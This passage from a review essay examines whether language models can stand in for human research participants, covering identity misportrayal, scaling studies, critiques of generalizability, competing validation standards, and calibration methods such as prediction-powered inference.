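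The richer information reduced stereotyping. Simulations based on people's short descriptions of themselves matched a purely demographic prediction 15.6 points more often than they matched the actual person. Simulations based on interviews and surveys matched the person 3.6 points more often than they matched the demographic prediction. The simulated attitudes also became less tied to ideology. The average strength of the correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.57 with demographics alone, 0.38 with the richer information, and 0.26 among the participants themselves.

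These results weaken the argument from training text, because an interview gives the model a group member's own account. But the study mostly scored choices among fixed answers, whereas Wang and her co-authors compared open-ended written answers from people and models, so whether the model could speak as group members do remains untested. Replacing the transcripts with bullet-point summaries lowered accuracy only slightly, from 69.4% to 68.7%, so the model seems to have relied mainly on the information people gave rather than how they spoke.

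Anthis and colleagues say much less about the moral objection. In a brief appendix, they observe that most critics make empirical arguments, and that the moral arguments tend to oppose relying entirely on technology, which they have not seen anyone propose. They acknowledge that people could lose paid work as research participants. But the objection that a model has no standing to speak for a group applies to any single study in which a model answers in the group's place, and they look forward to complete studies of that kind. The validation that Kozlowski and Evans call for would not resolve this objection either, because it can show that the answers are accurate but not that the group had a say.

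### Where the two sides meet

Wang and her co-authors moderated their position between 2024 and 2025. Their original title stated that models "cannot replace" human participants, while the 2025 title warns that models that do so "can harmfully misportray" identity groups. They also changed their description of models from "doomed to" misportray and flatten groups to "likely to" do so. Both versions allow some supplementary uses, such as pilot studies. The 2025 version also mentions cases where taking part might harm people, and lists interview transcripts among the alternatives to identity labels.

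Both sides therefore accept simulated pilot studies, but not with equal confidence. In 2024, Wang and colleagues suggested that the most cautious researchers should sometimes use a model only to prepare for a pilot study with people. This is sensible when identity matters to the topic, because a simulated pilot of a questionnaire on disability, for example, could miss objections that disabled people would raise, and the researcher would have no way of noticing.

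### Would better models remove the limits?

When Wang and colleagues called the limits inherent, they meant inherent to training on existing online text with the usual loss function. They made no claim about other methods, such as training on a dataset that links each text to its author's identity. Scale alone might still help. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 85 models that shared a design and a source of web text but differed in size and in the computing power used to train them. For opinions, the study compared the models' predictions with World Values Survey answers from groups defined by country, sex, age, education, class, religiosity and urban or rural residence. The error fell steadily as training computing power increased.

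The researchers then examined 35 larger models to see whether generally more capable ones were also better at simulating opinions. General test scores explained 60% of the variation in accuracy for Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. The relationship was strongest for places whose cities appeared most often in a sample of web text. Ziems and colleagues conclude that simulations of underrepresented populations will improve more slowly, and caution against using them.

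They are more optimistic about the effect of a large increase in computing power. The lowest average error was 0.48 for Myanmar and 0.23 for India, on a scale where zero is a perfect match. They estimate that 83 times as much computing power could bring Myanmar's error close to zero, assuming that each tenfold increase reduces the error by 0.25. But they also describe scaling as a power law, in which each tenfold increase removes a fixed proportion of the error. If 0.25 is the exponent in that law, 83 times the computing power would still leave an error of about 0.16. They advise treating such projections as rough estimates.

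This study used multiple-choice questions and models without instruction tuning, so it does not show whether newer chatbots misportray the groups that Wang and her co-authors studied. But it suggests that some failures come from a lack of suitable data. On one decision task where people differed in how much they valued future rewards, larger models initially did little better than smaller ones, but they outperformed them after additional training on data from psychological experiments.

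Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues provide more direct evidence about marginalized groups in *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They asked 193 people and five open models about stereotypes of 50 groups that combined several identities. The models rated groups such as Black, gay and transgender women more negatively than people did, and White, cisgender, heterosexual men more positively. For disability, race, nationality, language and socio-economic status, every model also fell below the researchers' four-fifths threshold for comparable accuracy across groups.

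The participants in this study were judging groups, not speaking as members of them, so an accurate simulation would reproduce any prejudice the participants held. The models exaggerated that prejudice, so they were inaccurate even by the standard that Anthis and colleagues propose.

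## What would show that a simulation can be trusted? Crockett and Messeri, and the rival standards of validation

In the studies of survey answers and identity groups, researchers could detect a model's errors because people had answered the same questions. When nobody has answered a question, researchers have to assume that a model that matched people's answers to other questions will also match them on this one. M. J. Crockett, a psychologist at Princeton University, and Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist of science and technology, argue that this assumption will lead researchers to overestimate how widely their findings apply.

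### The argument about generalization

Cognitive scientists have long drawn most of their participants from "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. Supporters of simulation hope it will include the people and situations that such research leaves out. Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, warn that it could do the opposite.

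Their first premise is that researchers check simulations against data from narrow samples and artificial tasks. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) traces this to online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which made it cheap to recruit participants and led scientists to favour tests that people can take alone at a computer. These tests miss people without computers and behaviour that a computer task cannot capture. Crockett and Messeri expect that checking simulations against the same data will widen the gap between "the complicated human and the tamed laboratory subject".

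The second premise is that success on these tasks encourages researchers to extend the method to other people and settings. One example is Centaur, a model fine-tuned on more than 10 million human responses from 160 psychology studies. According to Hullman and colleagues, its developers wrote that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language".

A third, implicit premise seems to be that the new settings have no human data that would expose a mistake. If they did, researchers would have less need to simulate. Crockett and Messeri conclude that researchers will believe their findings are more general than they are, which they call an "illusion of generalizability". This conclusion can hold even if a simulation of an untested population is accurate, because the researcher would have no good reason to think so.

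The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a careful researcher could decline to extend the method. But few researchers have tested how far it extends. Of the 53 studies that Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only one compared a model's predictions with people's for the same new scenarios.

Some models have failed when researchers changed a familiar task slightly. Nautilus describes a test in which Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Language models correctly answered that Sam would expect chocolate. When researchers made the bag transparent, the models still answered chocolate. Centaur judged cutting off a village elder's beard "to shame him" and "to shave him" to be morally equivalent. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (2026) reports a similar weakness across several behavioural studies. Models relied on accidental patterns in the data, and under new experimental conditions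 their predictions sometimes reversed the true relationship.

The evidence on other populations is more mixed. *Beyond WEIRD* (2025) compared real and simulated survey answers in three countries and found that the correlations tended to be weaker for non-WEIRD participants than for Americans. The simulated participants were also more progressive and more financially literate than real ones, but this error was smaller for the non-WEIRD participants.

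Better models may not solve the problem on their own. Nautilus cites work on reading times by the language scientists Byung-Doh Oh and Tal Linzen. People take longer to read improbable words, and until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word also estimated reading times better. Since then, better predictors have estimated reading times worse. People slow down partly because they can hold only a few words in memory. A large model has no such limit, so it underestimates the difficulty. This is an example of what Kozlowski and Evans call alien intelligence, and it counts against the hope that AI systems will become more humanlike as they improve.

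### From one vision of AI to a criticism of the industry

Crockett and Messeri's argument about simulated participants is part of their wider argument about AI in science. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) described four visions of AI's role, including the "Surrogate", which replaces human participants. They also warned of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists mistake the questions their tools can answer for all the questions worth asking. The savings from simulation make this a realistic concern. Nautilus mentions a study in which simulated exploratory research cost $2,125, while the researchers estimated that using human participants would have cost $375,000.

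Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, gives more attention to who controls the technology. Companies do not disclose their models' training data, and they change the models without warning. Scientists who depend on industry money also have a reason to choose questions that suit the industry. Crockett fears a scientific "monoculture", in which a few methods and questions dominate, and cites a paper co-written by James Evans, Kozlowski's main co-author, which found that AI tools increase scientists' impact but narrow science's focus.

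Crockett does not reject automation. Their laboratory uses machine learning to analyse social media, and the essay recommends open models, tools for specific tasks, and continued funding for qualitative and ethnographic research.

A commentary, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls the original critique "correct but incomplete". It objects that Crockett and Messeri don't distinguish between using models to replace participants and using them to make it easier to study a wider range of people. Cross-cultural studies are expensive, for example, and some marginalized communities resist ordinary recruitment. The commentary argues that language models can lower such barriers if researchers also validate the results with people. Crockett later supported task-specific tools, so little disagreement remains on this point. The distinction doesn't help Kozlowski and his co-authors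 much either, because they defend using models to replace participants, and the commentary accepts the critics' case against that use.

### Testing models on results they have not seen

To meet the challenge of generalization, Kozlowski and his co-authors propose testing models on data they have not seen, registering predictions before a study begins, and comparing those predictions with experts' forecasts. They also want researchers to map the conditions under which simulation works.

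Each proposal addresses a different problem. Testing on unseen data shows whether a model can do more than repeat published results. Registration prevents researchers from trying many prompts and reporting only the one that fit. Comparing the simulation with expert forecasts shows whether it adds anything useful to what any specialist would have guessed.

The strongest evidence for their position comes from *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues at Stanford University. The team collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, in which researchers had randomly assigned people to read different messages and then compared their answers. The team gave GPT-4 the same materials along with profiles of imaginary participants, averaged the simulated answers for each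 message, and took the difference between the averages as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real results and were at least as accurate as human forecasters.

The *Nature* version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It again reports a strong correlation, but describes the model as about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data cutoff, so memorization cannot explain the result. Leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, also did well, so researchers can repeat the test even if a company withdraws its model.

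However, GPT-4 consistently overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. This kind of error does not lower a correlation. If three messages change opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. A researcher could still use these predictions to pick the best message, but one who used them to choose a sample size would recruit only a quarter of the people required. Halving every prediction would help if the model exaggerated equally on all topics, but researchers would have to check that it does.

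The team also tested 606 effects from 15 "megastudies", large experiments that compare many treatments at once. The correlations were lower, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley adds that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts worked better than either alone, and that the predictions were somewhat more accurate for White and Republican samples.

Other studies found similar results. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, compared how well GPT-4 and 119 experts predicted the results of a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perception. The correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the experts, but only 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained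 models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On studies left out of the training data, this training brought their best model's predictions 36% closer to the distribution of human answers.

These results answer part of Crockett and Messeri's objection by showing that models can predict new experiments about as well as specialists. But the 70 experiments used text and American survey samples, so they tested whether models could generalize from one question to another within the kind of research that Crockett and Messeri consider too narrow. They provide little evidence about people who rarely answer surveys, or about behaviour away from a screen. Dillion and colleagues, who were early supporters of simulation, recognized the second limit in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), where they wrote that researchers would still need people to study behaviour such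 as littering, gestures and the movement of crowds.

Predicting an average effect is also easier than predicting a particular person's answers. In a 2025 Stanford University article, Anthis said that another year of work could bring substantial improvements if other researchers joined in. In September 2026, Gupta's *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* reported a new study in which "digital twins", simulations of specific individuals, did not yet reproduce those individuals' views.

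Hullman and colleagues describe a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments in which models reproduced 77% of the main effects in general, but only 42% in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. This suggests that the reliability of simulation varies by topic, and an account of where it works would have to record such differences.

Hullman and colleagues describe a method by Manning and Horton for rigorously estimating a model's accuracy across a defined set of scenarios. Researchers first define the complete set, for example every version of an economic game with a given range of players and budgets. They then choose scenarios at random, collect human answers to them, and use some to find the best prompts and the rest to measure accuracy. Because the test scenarios are a random sample, the researchers can estimate the model's accuracy for the whole set,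 with a margin of error, even if the model has memorized some scenarios. The estimate applies only to that set and to the population that supplied the human answers.

### What each side would accept as proof

The critics' papers set different tests. The table marks which of the requirements below are inferred from what the researchers measured or objected to.

| | What must match | Human data needed | For which use |
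|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and his co-authors | Predictions of results the model has not seen, judged beside expert forecasts | New studies with people; for very large simulations, tests of separate parts | Pilot and exploratory studies now, complete studies later |
| Bisbee and colleagues | Averages, spread and the links between traits and opinions, with stable results over time (inferred) | Real respondents' answers to the same survey questions (inferred) | Statistical conclusions about public opinion |
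| Wang and colleagues | Answers as varied as those of group members, and closer to them than to outsiders' imitations (inferred) | Open-ended answers from members of the group (inferred) | Supplementary uses; accuracy alone would not justify replacing people where identity gives an answer its authority |
| Crockett and Messeri | Behaviour beyond the samples and tasks already studied (inferred) | Data from the new people and settings themselves (inferred) | Any claim that a finding applies widely |

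A simulation can meet one standard and fail another. GPT-4 ranked the effects in the 70 experiments well, but a model can rank effects correctly while giving answers that vary far too little to meet Bisbee and colleagues' standard. Crockett and Messeri's standard is the hardest to meet because it requires data from the places where researchers most want to avoid collecting them.

### Why resemblance is not enough

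All four standards depend on simulated and human results being similar. Hullman and colleagues argue that similarity can justify exploratory work but cannot support a firm conclusion about people, however close the match.

They draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues, which gives two conditions for using simulated answers directly in place of human ones. First, the model must not have learned from the scenarios used to test it, because having seen them would make it do better on the test than on new cases. Researchers can seldom verify the first condition, because the developers of the largest commercial models do not publish their training data. Second, the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

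The second condition can fail even when the average error is zero. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much more Democrats donate to a charity than Republicans, and studies equal numbers of each. The model overestimates Democrats' donations by $2 and underestimates Republicans' by $2. The overall average is exactly right, but the difference between the parties is wrong by $4. In a regression with one trait, Z, and an error in the simulated answer, ε, the mistake in the coefficient is

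bias = Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

so any link between the errors and the trait produces a false result. High accuracy does not prevent this. In a demonstration by Egami and colleagues, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but a regression on its labels had a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

To rule out such errors, a researcher would need to know how people would have answered, which would make the simulation unnecessary. The model's own explanations can't replace that knowledge. Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that such explanations omit factors that influenced the model's answers, which is a reason for caution about the justifications in the COVID-19 study.

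Even the exploratory studies that Kozlowski and his co-authors recommend could waste researchers' effort. In the replication of 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. A model with both rates would be useless for screening ideas, since it would produce an effect about as often where people show none as where they show one. The two figures are maximums and may come from different models, but they suggest that researchers should use simulations to rank ideas and ignore whether a simulated effect is statistically significant.

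### Calibration: correcting the model with a human sample

Calibration uses a small human sample to estimate and correct the error in a large set of simulated answers. The model doesn't need to be accurate, because the researcher measures its error directly.

Suppose a researcher asks for approval of a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. A large set of simulated respondents gives an average of 62. The researcher also interviews 500 people and simulates those same 500. The people's answers average 55, while the model's answers for them average 60. The model is therefore 5 points too high where the researcher can check it, and the corrected estimate is

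62 − (60 − 55) = 57

It may seem odd not to use the human average of 55. But the model gave the 500 people a lower average than it gave the large set, 60 compared with 62. If its predictions are informative, the 500 probably happened to be slightly less favourable than the population as a whole, and the corrected figure allows for that. A more general version of the method, prediction-powered inference, lets the researcher decide how far to trust this information:

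estimate = 55 + λ × (62 − 60)

The estimate is 57 with λ at 1 and 55 with λ at 0, where the simulation has no influence. The researcher chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise, so in large samples a poor model contributes little to the estimate and does not harm it.

The method assumes that the 500 people come from the same population as the simulated profiles, ideally by random selection, or that the researcher can correct for the difference with weights. A researcher could not use a sample of students to estimate the model's error for pensioners. The method also assumes that the developers did not train the model on these people's answers, which would make its error on them misleadingly small, and that the sample is large enough to estimate the error reliably. Even then, the correction is right on average over many samples but may be wrong in any one of them.

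So far, the benefits have been modest. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The result was as precise as a study with at most 11,275 people, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues applied the method to two large social surveys, using 100 human answers, and gained up to 14%.

The mathematics shows why the gains are small. When the simulated sample is very large and λ has its best value, n people provide about as much information about an average as

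n / (1 − ρ²)

people would without the model, where ρ is the correlation between the model's answers and those of the same individuals. With a correlation of 0.35, 500 people are worth about 570. With 0.7, they would be worth 980. The correlation of 0.85 in the 70 experiments does not enter this formula, because it describes how well the model predicted average effects across experiments. Calibration needs a model that can tell one person from another, which simulations have done much less well. People also change their answers from one occasion to the next, which limits how well any model could do.

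Hullman and colleagues also warn that once researchers have interviewed enough people to measure the model's error, they may already have enough data to answer their question without the model. They think the extra precision is most likely to be worthwhile where the stakes are high and money is short, as in research on health programmes.

### When there is nobody left to ask

Calibration can help with some of the uses that Kozlowski and Evans propose. A researcher who can reach a modest number of people from a small minority can use their answers to correct a larger simulation. Nobody can yet supply the answers for future attitudes, but a researcher can register a forecast and check it later.

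Calibration cannot validate the central use in Kozlowski's work with his co-authors, the simulation of past populations. For the COVID-19 study, surveys from 2019 could reveal the model's error on abortion or gun control, but applying the same correction to masks would assume that the error is the same there. Calibration is meant to avoid such assumptions, and this one did not hold across topics in the World Values Survey.

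Researchers could still build a track record for historical simulations. For example, they could train a model only on text from before 1970 and have it predict survey results from the 1970s. This would test the model on unseen data, and it fits the proposal by Kozlowski and his colleagues to train models on successive periods. Repeated success would give researchers better grounds for trusting such models on questions that no pollster asked, but they still could not measure the error in any particular answer.
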